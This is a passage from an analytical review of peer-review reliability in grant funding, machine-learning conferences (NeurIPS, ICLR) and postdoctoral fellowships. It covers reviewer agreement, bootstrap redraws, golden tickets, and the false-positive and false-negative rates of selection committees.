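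Graves and colleagues used a method called the bootstrap, which treats the scores a proposal received as a sample of those it might have received. For a panel of nine, a computer draws nine scores at random from the nine real ones, putting each back before the next draw, so some members' scores count twice or more and, on average, about a third are left out. It then averages each proposal's new scores and ranks the proposals again. After many redraws, the researchers sorted the proposals into those that ranked above the funding line every time, sometimes or never.

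| Result over all redraws | Proposals the council funded (620) | Proposals it rejected (2,085) |
|---|---|---|
| Always above the line | 255 (41%) | none |
| Sometimes above it | 365 (59%) | 423 (20%) |
| Never above it | none | 1,662 (80%) |

Only 9% of all proposals won in every redraw, and 61% never won. The 59% is the share of winners that missed out in at least one redraw, and it counts a winner that missed out once the same as one that missed out half the time. It therefore isn't the chance that a winner would have lost in any single redraw.

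The 80% is the more direct test of whether weak proposals are easy to spot, but much of the difference between it and the 41% comes from where the line was. If we treat the panels as one pool, the uncertain proposals run from roughly the top 9% to the top 39%. On a bell curve, that is about half a standard deviation on each side of the line. So panels were about as unsure just below the line as just above it, and most rejections were safe because most proposals were far below it. If the line were at the median, the uncertain proposals would be the ones near the median.

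These results still support filtering, since rejecting the bottom half would have excluded hardly any proposals that these panels might have funded.

Panels also varied widely in consistency. In the least consistent one, only one proposal won every time, and another ranked anywhere from fifth to last. In the most consistent, every member gave the same score to each of six proposals, and all six always won. Graves and colleagues suggested that panels might sort proposals into certain awards, certain rejections and a middle group for a random draw. Other researchers later used Swiss proposals to develop a statistical method for finding such a middle group.

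The redraws may understate how much separate panels would differ, because they reuse scores that members gave after hearing the same discussion, usually led by the two members assigned to the proposal. Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to disagree more, and proposed an experiment to test this. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has since compared duplicate committees, and the Australian council's early-career fellowships have provided a smaller test.

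In the fellowship test, two panels judged the same 60 applications without knowing which ones were duplicates. They funded the same 23% and rejected the same 60%, so they agreed on 83%. If the two panels made about the same number of awards, each chose nearly three-quarters of the other's winners, compared with the roughly 60% that NSF's correlation would predict at the same funding rate. The sample is too small to be sure of a difference, since the 95% confidence interval for overall agreement runs from 73% to 92%, which includes the 75% that NSF's correlation would predict. But the result is some evidence that panels can agree fairly well about early-career researchers.

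### When every application is strong

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found no agreement among 43 reviewers about the quality of 25 NIH applications, either in the scores or in the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The estimated reliability of a single reviewer was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.14.

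But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, some straight away and others after revision. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton 2018), the University of Wisconsin's announcement of the study, reports that the team proposed filtering applications and then holding a lottery. The study can't show whether the filtering would work, because it included almost no applications to filter out.

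Erosheva and colleagues wrote their paper largely in reply. As described earlier, they too found zero reliability among the better-scored NIH applications, and they think this is to be expected when all the applications are strong. They add that the usual way of estimating reliability can produce a zero by chance. It takes the variation between applications' average scores, subtracts the amount that reviewer disagreement alone would produce, and reports zero if the remainder is negative. With only two or three reviewers per application, that can easily happen even when the true reliability is above zero.

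The reply is mostly right, but it probably exaggerates how far agreement should fall. Erosheva and colleagues selected the top applications and measured agreement on them using the same scores. An application with one poor score gets into that group only if its other scores are unusually good, so its reviewers seem to disagree more than fresh reviewers would. Pier and colleagues used fresh reviewers. In the model of noisy review, if a panel of three picks the best 18% of applications, a new reviewer of those applications should still have a reliability of about 0.21. That is well below the 0.34 for all NIH applications but above Pier and colleagues' whole interval.

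A larger experiment also found low agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. Half were proposals that NIH had funded at the first attempt, and half were the original versions of proposals that it funded only after revision, so the pool was probably more varied than the top 18%. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. That estimate is within Pier and colleagues' interval, so the two experiments are compatible.

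Reviewers agree a little about strong applications, but apparently less than we would expect even for applications that differ so little in quality. This gives some support to the stronger claim that scores lose value near the top. It isn't conclusive, because the experiment differed from real review in ways that could matter. For example, Forscher and colleagues replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, whereas NIH reviewers know whose work they are judging, and some of their agreement may come from shared views of the applicants' reputations.

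The evidence that reviewers agree more about weak applications than strong ones is modest. In Erosheva and colleagues' data, reliability was zero within any top group smaller than about 70% of applications, but within bottom groups it was zero only up to about 45%. They conclude that reviewers are generally better at telling weak applications apart, perhaps because reviewers concentrate on separating the weakest from the rest. Reviewers might distinguish better among top applications if a funder made that a separate task, for example by having them compare applications in pairs.

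Graves and colleagues also cite a study in which two similar review processes assessed the same 248 proposals. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the processes scored 0.29 for the ranking but 0.44 when the proposals were only divided into clearly fundable and not clearly fundable. Some of that improvement is automatic, since two categories leave fewer ways to disagree.

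### Does discussion help?

Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) tested whether a panel's discussion corrects individual reviewers' mistakes. They randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which scored the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Wang reports that the panels' scores agreed no better after discussion than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores had.

For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) assembled and recorded four mock NIH panels with 42 experienced reviewers in total. They gave the panels 25 cancer-research applications, 16 of which NIH had funded at the first attempt. As at NIH, each panel discussed only the better-scored half of its applications. The panels barely agreed on which applications to discuss. Five of the 25 were not discussed by any panel, compared with about three expected if each panel had chosen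 at random.

The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| The same reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| The whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. The comparison between panels is somewhat unfair, because only the better-scored applications have post-discussion scores. But among the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores still grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on NIH's nine-point scale (p = 0.051).

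A likely explanation is that discussion makes reviewers' opinions less independent. Averaging three independent scores cancels some of their errors. If all three reviewers converge on one person's view, the panel's score is as noisy as that person's, and the gaps between panels should grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. In this small sample, they grew by a factor of about 1.8.

In one of the recorded meetings, three reviewers had each given an application a 4 (on this scale, lower is better). The chair said that "four is a very high score" for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed to 5. That panel's final score was 50 on a scale from 10 to 90, while another panel gave the same application 30.

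Differences in harshness between panels may explain some of the disagreement, and NIH's percentiles would correct for them, but they can't explain all of it. Another application got an excellent 20 from the panel that was harshest on average and a 50 from the most lenient. A third panel gave it 29, and a fourth declined to discuss it.

Wang cites an analysis of many panels in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. But agreement within a panel after its meeting is weak evidence that another panel would agree with it. That is a reason to treat Graves and colleagues' redraws as a lower limit on disagreement.

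### How many reviewers a stable score needs

If individual reviewers are noisy, a funder can use more of them. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number J needed to raise the reliability from R for one reviewer to a target T for the average:

J = T(1 − R) / (R(1 − T)).

If R is 0.34, the figure for all NIH applications, and the target is 0.8, then J = (0.8 × 0.66) / (0.34 × 0.2) = 7.8, so a funder needs eight reviewers. With Forscher and colleagues' figure for strong applications, the funder needs six times as many.

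| Target reliability | Reviewers needed across all applications (R = 0.34) | Reviewers needed among strong applications (R = 0.077) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 108 |

Filtering a full pool with three or four reviewers is therefore reasonable, but ranking the remaining proposals reliably would take more reviewers than almost any funder could recruit. The formula applies only when reviewers score independently, not when they score after a discussion.

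Very small panels can reject even the best applications. Mayo and colleagues (2006) studied a competition at McGill University's health research institute in which a committee of 11 and pairs of reviewers assessed the same 32 proposals. According to Wang, the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which pair reviewed it.

Researchers disagree about how many reviewers are enough. Wang cites a study of 280 applications that found no material gain beyond four, but it measured how well the reviewers' average predicted the funding board's decision, which might have been different on another day. Graves and colleagues cite an estimate that NIH would need 38,416 reviews per grant for high precision. That is the number needed to fix an average to within 0.01 of a point when individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, and hardly any funding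 decision needs that precision. Graves and colleagues favoured panels of 11 and estimated that each additional secure decision would cost about A$18,500, or 3% of the average grant.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Reviewers can agree for bad reasons. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers in their experiment agreed most about the quality of the investigator. They suspect that the reviewers were counting past grants and publications, which anyone can do consistently whether or not the counts predict good work. The reviewers agreed less about the significance of the research, for which it would take at least 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5.

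Disagreement may also be informative. Cole argued in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, a later commentary on Cicchetti's review, that low reliability reflects how little scientists agree at the frontier of any field, and is not a fault of peer review. Boudreau adds that specialists notice different things in the same proposal. For example, a statistician and a clinician could score the same trial very differently and each be right about the part they understand.

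Disagreement among reviewers can make a panel more accurate. Suppose each of three reviewers' scores has a correlation of 0.3 with a project's eventual success. If the reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, their average has a correlation of about 0.35 with success. If they have a correlation of only 0.3 with one another, that figure rises to about 0.41, because the reviewers share fewer mistakes. A funder that chose reviewers who tend to agree could therefore end up with worse projects, even though its scores were more reliable.

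## Machine-learning conferences, where rejected work can be followed

The grant studies described so far contain almost no results for rejected applicants. Machine-learning conferences offer a close substitute. Researchers in the field publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers and reject most of them. Authors often post a rejected paper online or publish it elsewhere, where other researchers can cite it. It is therefore possible to identify both false positives (accepted papers that hardly anyone cites) and false negatives (rejected papers that become influential).

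### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two committees, and had both committees judge those papers independently. Each paper had at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and helps decide whether to accept the paper. Before the results came in, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%.

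NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two experiments.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
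| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Most of the public reaction was to the finding that a second committee would have replaced half of the accepted papers. As with the NSF proposals, the correlations imply about that much turnover. If scores follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.55 and 0.59 at these acceptance rates mean that a second committee would replace 48% and 49% of the accepted papers. These correlations are only slightly lower than NSF's.

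Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become noisier as the conference grew. The two disagreement rates are even closer than they look, because the 2021 figure counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the 2021 rate is 26.6%.

Many of the disagreements were mild. In 2021 the area chairs could mark a decision as one they wouldn't mind changing, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Some authors replied in detail only to the committee that had given their paper the higher score, which may have exaggerated the disagreement a little.

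NeurIPS also chooses a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlights". One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, and they agreed on three. Random choice would produce about one match. If the committees were as reliable at the top as they were overall, we would expect about seven matches, but would still see three or fewer about one time in ten. The result therefore suggests, but only weakly, that they were less reliable at the top. The committees also considered things other than quality, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience.

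Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the reviewers' shared view of the paper, the reviewer's harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. With harshness removed, the shared and personal parts contributed almost equally to the variation in scores, so two reviewers' scores should have a correlation of 0.50. They treat this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But each committee averaged at least three reviewers' scores, and by the Spearman-Brown formula two such averages should have a correlation of about 0.75. The committees agreed less than that, perhaps because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other in discussion, as they did in the mock NIH panels. In 2021, the correlation between committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after author replies and discussion.

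### Citations of accepted and rejected papers

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations each submission had received. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate, and analysed accepted and rejected papers separately because appearing at NeurIPS probably brings citations by itself.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so it could easily be zero. Among the rejected papers the researchers could trace, it was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.04. The researchers concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

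This is some of the most direct evidence for the claim that reviewers can filter but not rank, and it avoids the main weakness of the NIH studies because it includes the rejected work. But range restriction explains part of the contrast, since the accepted papers are only the top quarter. In the model of noisy review, a correlation of 0.22 among the bottom three-quarters implies about 0.15 among the top quarter. Cortes and Lawrence found 0.05, which is nearly two standard errors lower and so is moderate evidence that the scores were also less informative near the top.

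The reviewers still seem to have known something useful about the accepted papers. Their yes-or-no answers on whether each paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use and cite. Each reviewer chose how to weight rigour, clarity, originality and significance in the overall score, and rigour may not attract many citations.

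Authors seem to know things about their papers that reviewers don't. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) asked people with several submissions to ICML 2023, another large machine-learning conference, to rank their own papers. These rankings separated highly cited papers from less cited ones better than the review scores did, among both accepted and rejected papers. The gap in citations between authors' favourites and their other papers was widest where the review scores were highest. If that is right, the differences between top papers are partly predictable, and reviewers miss some of what there is to predict. (Authors may also promote their favourites harder, which would earn those papers more citations whether or not they were better.)

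But a funder couldn't just ask applicants how good they are. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, the median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when about 26% of papers were accepted. Co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Other conferences and journals had published 427 of them, a third of all rejections, many at venues that Cortes and Lawrence consider top-tier. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. There is no overall false-negative rate, because calculating one would require citation counts for the 584 papers they couldn't find and a cutoff for success.

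### Golden tickets

If panels reject some work that turns out to be important, a funder might want a way to rescue it. One proposal is the golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer secure funding for an application that the rest of the panel would turn down. Supporters worry that averaging scores favours proposals that nobody objects to over proposals that one expert thinks are brilliant, and so loses information that the expert has.

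Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used a version of this rule since 2017 in a programme called the Villum Experiment, which gives researchers 1 to 2 million Danish kroner for up to two years. The applications are anonymous. Three reviewers from outside Denmark rate each one, and Villum Fonden forbids them to discuss their assessments with one another. Each reviewer can cast one "decisive vote" for an application they think is extraordinary. According to Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process*, the foundation tries to fund every application that receives such a vote.

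NSF has been considering golden tickets for several years. In *US National Science Foundation looks to shake up funding* (2023), an article in the news service Science|Business, the NSF official Erwin Gianchandani said that consensus decisions sometimes cause "a certain regression to the mean". He wanted to start with research close to the market, because finding out whether a golden ticket had picked better basic research might take 15 to 20 years. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a September 2026 memo from the official then performing the director's duties, lists golden tickets among several review methods the agency will try. NSF is also setting up an Office of Metascience to test new ways of reviewing and funding research.

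There is little evidence about whether golden tickets work. The Science|Business article reports that, according to Villum Fonden, a sizeable share of its winners would have lost under a consensus system. If so, the scheme changes who wins, but this doesn't show whether those winners do better than the applicants they displaced. The published study of the decisive vote relied on interviews and surveys about how grant-holders perceived risk.

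### Rules for rescuing rejected papers

Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on rejected papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviews and scores for rejected as well as accepted submissions. No one has run the two-committee experiment at ICLR, but its reviewers are probably about as noisy as those at NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise from ICLR's public scores and simulated two committees of three reviewers for 2021. The simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real ones at NeurIPS.

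Wang took 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020, when the scoring scale was unusual, and papers that authors withdrew. Suppose the conference had room for a few more papers each year. Wang compared several rules for choosing them, always with the same number of places:

- Mean score: take the rejected papers with the highest average score, which amounts to moving the cutoff down.
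- Highest score: take the papers with the best single review.
- Disagreement: take the papers whose scores vary most.
- Minority support: take the papers with the biggest gap between their best and second-best scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. This is the rule meant to capture the lone enthusiast.
- Lottery: draw at random from all the rejected papers.

The outcome was each paper's citation percentile among submissions from the same year, counting citations over two years. The table shows how many percentile points each rule gained over the lottery, with 95% intervals, when the extra places equalled 1% or 10% of the papers accepted that year.

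| Rule | 1% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 10.69 (2.73 to 15.98) | 6.63 (4.11 to 8.66) |
| Highest score | 9.23 (2.07 to 16.29) | 5.61 (3.59 to 8.47) |
| Disagreement | 0.71 (−6.28 to 8.90) | 1.91 (−0.26 to 4.29) |
| Minority support | 3.77 (−6.62 to 10.35) | −1.12 (−3.58 to 1.02) |

At the 10% budget, choosing papers by mean score clearly beat the lottery, but choosing papers with one unusually keen reviewer did not. Choosing by highest score also beat the lottery, but only because papers with a very good review tend to have a good average. Once Wang adjusted for the average and the number of reviewers, the advantage disappeared. Wang also paired papers that had the same average score but differed in whether any reviewer had scored them above that year's estimated acceptance threshold. Across 698 pairs, the difference in citations was 0.17 percentile points, with an interval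 from −2.60 to 2.76.

The model of noisy review would predict this, because when reviewers are independent, the average contains all the information in the scores about a paper's quality. Among papers with the same average, a paper with one glowing review must also have worse reviews to balance it, and the glowing review is more likely to be due to luck.

Wang describes minority support as equivalent to a lottery at the 10% budget, meaning that any difference is probably smaller than five percentile points. That description is a bit generous, because Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, and a three-point margin would not have supported the same conclusion. A small benefit or harm is still possible.

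It also tests scores rather than real golden tickets, which might work differently. A reviewer with only one ticket has to compare all the applications they have read and may draw on knowledge that a score can't express. At ICLR, 62% of the rejected papers had at least one reviewer who scored them above the estimated threshold, so this kind of support was far more common than a golden ticket would be. Villum Fonden could run a better test by comparing the projects that won through decisive votes with those next in line on average score.

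### How much the scores can rank

Wang's results are good evidence that ranking can work better than chance, but the signal is modest. A gain of 6.63 percentile points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A paper chosen by mean score would be cited more than a randomly drawn rejected paper about 57% of the time.

These papers are also just below the acceptance line, while Cortes and Lawrence's near-zero correlation is for papers above it, so both results could be true. Scores might help a funder decide which near-misses to add but be useless for picking the best of the winners.

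Even among rejected papers, the comparison with a lottery somewhat overstates the value of ranking. Wang's lottery draws from every rejected paper, including the very weak ones, whereas funders usually hold a lottery only among applications that have passed a filter. Part of the 6.63 points therefore comes from avoiding bad papers, which a filter would do too. It would be more useful for a funder to know whether scores can rank the near-misses. The gain was larger at the 1% budget than at the 10% budget, as we would expect if they can, but the intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence.

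### Papers without a citation record

Wang could not find citation outcomes for 30.2% of the rejected papers. Under 4% of the papers in each edition up to 2021 have no outcome, compared with 39% to 45% in each edition from 2022 to 2024. If the missing papers differ from the rest, for example because authors abandoned the worst ones, the comparison could be biased.

The main result holds under several plausible assumptions about the missing papers. When Wang gave every missing paper the lowest citation percentile, the advantage of mean score over the lottery rose to 9.88 points. When he gave them the average of the other rejected papers, it fell to 5.05. The advantage was also larger, at about 10.8 points, in the editions up to 2022, where the records are more complete. The result for minority support is less secure, because 231 of the 686 papers that rule selected at the 10% budget had no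 recorded outcome. Without any assumptions about the missing papers, its true effect could be anywhere from 31 points worse than a lottery to 30 points better.

Papers with no matching record may still have been published. Wang checked 150 of these and found another version of eight. For 107 more, Wang found a possible match but couldn't confirm it, which is often difficult when authors change a paper's title. By contrast, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) reports that 71.2% of 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions never reappeared anywhere. The two studies cover different papers, but a gap this wide suggests that estimates of what happens to rejected work depend heavily on how researchers search for it.

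### Average success and rare success

People who favour golden tickets mostly want more breakthroughs, which an average citation percentile measures poorly. A paper with 10,000 citations counts for hardly more than one that just makes the top 1% of its year. A rule that picked many weak papers and one transformative one could look worse than a lottery on this measure and still be the better choice. Wang acknowledges that finding no effect on the average doesn't rule out an effect on the extremes.

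Some evidence suggests that review scores miss unusual work in particular. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* compared review scores with a measure of how much each paper later changed the direction of research. Reviewers seemed well calibrated on papers that stayed within one topic, but they scored papers that crossed topics too low. This resembles the penalty for risk in NIH renewals. It would justify looking harder at work that crosses fields, but it doesn't show that a lone high score is a good way to find such work.

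### From papers to proposals and people

A conference reviewer reads a finished paper with results. A grant reviewer has to guess whether a plan will work, and someone choosing a fellow has to guess what a person will do over several years, perhaps on a topic they haven't picked yet. So we might expect scores to predict less for proposals and people than for papers. But authors can revise a rejected paper before resubmitting it, so its citations may belong to a better version than the one the reviewers rejected, which would hide some of the reviewers' skill. A fellowship panel could also learn things from references and interviews that it couldn't learn from an anonymous paper.

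Mistaken rejections also have different consequences for conference papers than for grant and fellowship applicants. A good paper that one committee rejects can go to another conference within weeks, and because committees disagree so much, it has a fair chance there. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers must make errors, inconsistent ones are better than ones that always exclude the same kind of work. A rejected grant applicant may never do the project, and a rejected fellowship applicant may leave the field. A second chance matters more to these applicants and is harder to get.

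The noise in conference reviewing also affects funders, because applicants list conference papers on their CVs. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, especially early in a career. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. An acceptance is evidence of quality, but when an applicant has submitted only one or two papers, whether they have a NeurIPS paper depends a good deal on luck.

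## Postdoctoral fellowships: following both the chosen and the rejected

A postdoctoral fellowship pays a recent PhD graduate to work for a few years in an established laboratory. The committee mainly judges the person, and applicants go on publishing whether or not they win. Researchers can therefore look up what the rejected applicants did next, which is rarely possible with rejected projects. A few European programmes have given researchers access to their records for such studies, which measured the rates of both false positives and false negatives.

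### Two EMBO programmes

In *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (2008), Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin studied two programmes of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), where Wallon and Ledin worked. The Long-Term Fellowship supports postdoctoral researchers for up to two years. The Young Investigator programme is for scientists who have run their own laboratory for about four years.

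In both programmes, an EMBO member who knew the field interviewed each applicant and wrote a report. Every member of the selection committee then scored the applicant from 1 to 10. The committee ranked the applicants by average score and made its decisions after a debate.

In 1998, 668 people applied for the fellowship and 130 won. Bornmann and his co-authors counted the papers each applicant published from 1999 to the beginning of 2006. Winners published 31% more papers than rejected applicants, and their papers each received about 22% more citations (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%) after adjusting for age, length and number of authors. Among the 297 Young Investigator applicants of 2001 and 2002, of whom 39 won, the differences were 31% for papers and 49% for citations per paper.

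To estimate how often the committee was wrong, they calculated each applicant's h index from the papers the applicant published after applying. A scientist has an h index of 5 if five of their papers have at least five citations each, but not six with at least six. A winner counted as a false positive if their h index was no higher than the median for rejected applicants. A rejected applicant counted as a false negative if their h index was at least as high as the median for winners.

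These are two different cutoffs, but the fellowship counts make sense only if the two medians were one point apart. In that case, both cutoffs give the same result, and an applicant counts as successful if they reached the winners' median.

| 1998 fellowship applicants | Reached the winners' median | Fell short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awarded | 82 | 48 | 130 |
| Rejected | 258 | 280 | 538 |
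| Total | 340 | 328 | 668 |

The false-positive rate is 48 out of 130 awards, or 37%. The false-negative rate is 258 out of 538 rejections, or 48%. Bornmann and colleagues also give both errors as shares of all 668 applicants, 7% and 39%. The 7% looks low partly because the committee made only 130 awards, which capped that share at 19%.

Whether 37% and 48% are good depends on what was possible. The next table compares the committee with a lottery among all applicants and with a committee that made no mistakes.

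| | Lottery | EMBO committee | Perfect committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes among 130 winners | 66 | 82 | 130 |
| False positives, as a share of awards | 49% | 37% | 0% |
| False negatives, as a share of rejections | 51% | 48% | 39% |

So the committee achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over a lottery. Most of its false negatives were unavoidable, since even a perfect committee with 130 fellowships would have rejected 210 of the 340 applicants who later succeeded. In the model of noisy review, these results correspond to a correlation of about 0.2 between the committee's ranking and later output, though with a sample this size, anything from 0.1 to 0.35 is plausible.

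"Failure" is also a harsh word for what this study measured, because the line runs through the middle of the pool and about half the applicants had to fall below it however good they were. EMBO accepted applications only from people with a first-author paper in an international journal, and at most 23 of the 668 published nothing in the next seven years. The committee had hardly any outright failures to filter out, so its error rates mostly reflect how well it could rank competent applicants.

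The Young Investigator committee did better, with a false-positive rate of 26% (10 of 39 awards) and a false-negative rate of 32% (83 of 258 rejections). Bornmann and his co-authors think more advanced scientists' futures are easier to predict because they have longer records. That is plausible, but with only 39 awards, the difference in false positives could easily be due to chance.

The rates also depend heavily on how long researchers wait before measuring success. Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, in *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, reanalysed the same 1998 decisions using only three years of later papers. The winners still had a higher average h index, 3.6 against 2.9, but the false-positive rate rose to 56% and the false-negative rate to 52%, both worse than chance. After three years most applicants have an h index of only a few points, and the two groups'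 medians must have coincided, because under this definition the false-positive rate can't exceed 50% if the winners' median is higher. Everyone at the shared median then counts as a mistake, whether accepted or rejected, so the averages are a better guide here than the error rates.

### The Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds

The Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, a German foundation for basic biomedical research, gave postdoctoral fellowships until 1995. An outside expert reviewed each application, a staff member interviewed the applicant, and a board of seven scientists decided. The board settled 76% of all its fellowship cases, including doctoral ones, in the first of up to three rounds of discussion.

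In *Convergent validation of peer review decisions using the h index*, Bornmann and Daniel (2007) applied the same definitions of error to 414 postdoctoral applicants, of whom 64 won. About a third of the decisions were wrong for both the winners and the rejected applicants, which gives roughly this table.

| Boehringer applicants | h index of 3 or more | h index below 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
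| Awarded | about 43 | about 21 | 64 |
| Rejected | about 117 | about 233 | 350 |

The false-positive rate is about 21 out of 64 and the false-negative rate about 117 out of 350. The h indices come from 1,586 papers, all of which the applicants had published before applying (Bornmann and Daniel, 2006, *Selecting scientific excellence through committee peer review*). The table therefore shows how often the board departed from applicants' past records. It can't show whether those departures were mistakes, since an applicant with a thin record may have gone on to do excellent work. EMBO's figures, which people sometimes cite alongside these, measure something else.

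Bornmann and Daniel (2005), in *Selection of research fellowship recipients by committee peer review*, report that the foundation asked 433 former doctoral and postdoctoral fellows for their publication lists, and 225 replied. Papers by those who had stayed in academic research were cited well above the average for their fields, and Bornmann and Daniel concluded that the board's decisions had high predictive validity.

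That conclusion is too strong. The study had no rejected applicants to compare the fellows with, and nearly half the fellows didn't reply. It also left out the 84 respondents (37%) who had gone into industry, medicine, patent law or other work. These are false positives if the purpose of a fellowship is to produce academic scientists, though leaving academia isn't necessarily a failure.

### Winners against the best of the rejected

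A committee that could filter but not rank would pick winners who did better than the average rejected applicant, but no better than the strongest rejected applicants. Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar therefore compared the winners with both groups. They used data from the two EMBO programmes and from 671 psychology and economics applications to the Dutch research council's social science division, including some for career grants. For the "best rejected" group, they chose the rejected applicants whose earlier papers had the most citations on average, taking as many as there were winners.

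The table covers the three years after each application. The last two columns show how many more citations each of the winners' papers received, after adjusting for length, co-authors and age.

| Programme | Average h index: winners | All rejected | Best rejected | Winners' citations against all rejected | Against best rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBO fellowships | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 | +21% | −17% |
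| EMBO Young Investigators | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 | +34% | −15% |
| Dutch psychology | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | +32% | +7% |
| Dutch economics | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | +2% | −29% |

Winners' papers were cited significantly more than those of rejected applicants as a whole everywhere except in economics. Winners' papers were cited less than those of the best rejected applicants in three of the four programmes, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The EMBO winners still had a higher h index than the best rejected applicants, while the Dutch winners had a lower one.

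Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2009) had already found a similar pattern in a larger set of 1,273 Dutch applications, using applicants' records at the time they applied. The council separated applicants with above-average records from those with below-average ones. Among the above-average applicants, however, those with better records or better reviews were no more likely to win an award. This partly reflects what the council wanted, since it also weighed the topic, the usefulness to society and the quality of the proposal.

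The comparison with the best rejected applicants is less damaging to ranking than it looks, because it sets all the winners, including those funded by mistake, against only the strongest of the rejected. Suppose a committee funds a fifth of its applicants and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. The average winner is then about 0.7 standard deviations above the average applicant, but the best quarter of the rejected by true quality would average about 1.0 above. The winners would therefore do worse in this comparison even though the committee's ranking was useful. The best rejected were also chosen with hindsight, using citations up to 2006 for people who applied to EMBO in 1998.

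A fairer test takes only shortlisted applicants and compares the later careers of those the committee chose with those of the people who narrowly missed out. *Talent Identification at the limits of Peer Review* (Klaus and del Álamo, 2018) did this for the top-ranked applicants to EMBO's 2007 fellowships, using their career progress by 2017. Once EMBO had pre-selected the most promising candidates, its choices among them were "not substantially better than random selection". Del Álamo worked for the fellowship programme at the time, so the criticism came partly from inside. He and Klaus proposed using peer review to find the high-quality applications and then drawing lots among them.

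This is the best evidence from fellowships that reviewers can filter but not rank, though range restriction applies here too. Range restriction would shrink a correlation of 0.2 to about 0.1 among the top fifth, and reliably detecting a correlation that small takes nearly 800 people, more than applied in the whole 1998 round. The committee may therefore have no ability to rank the shortlist, or it may have the same weak ability that the 1998 figures imply.

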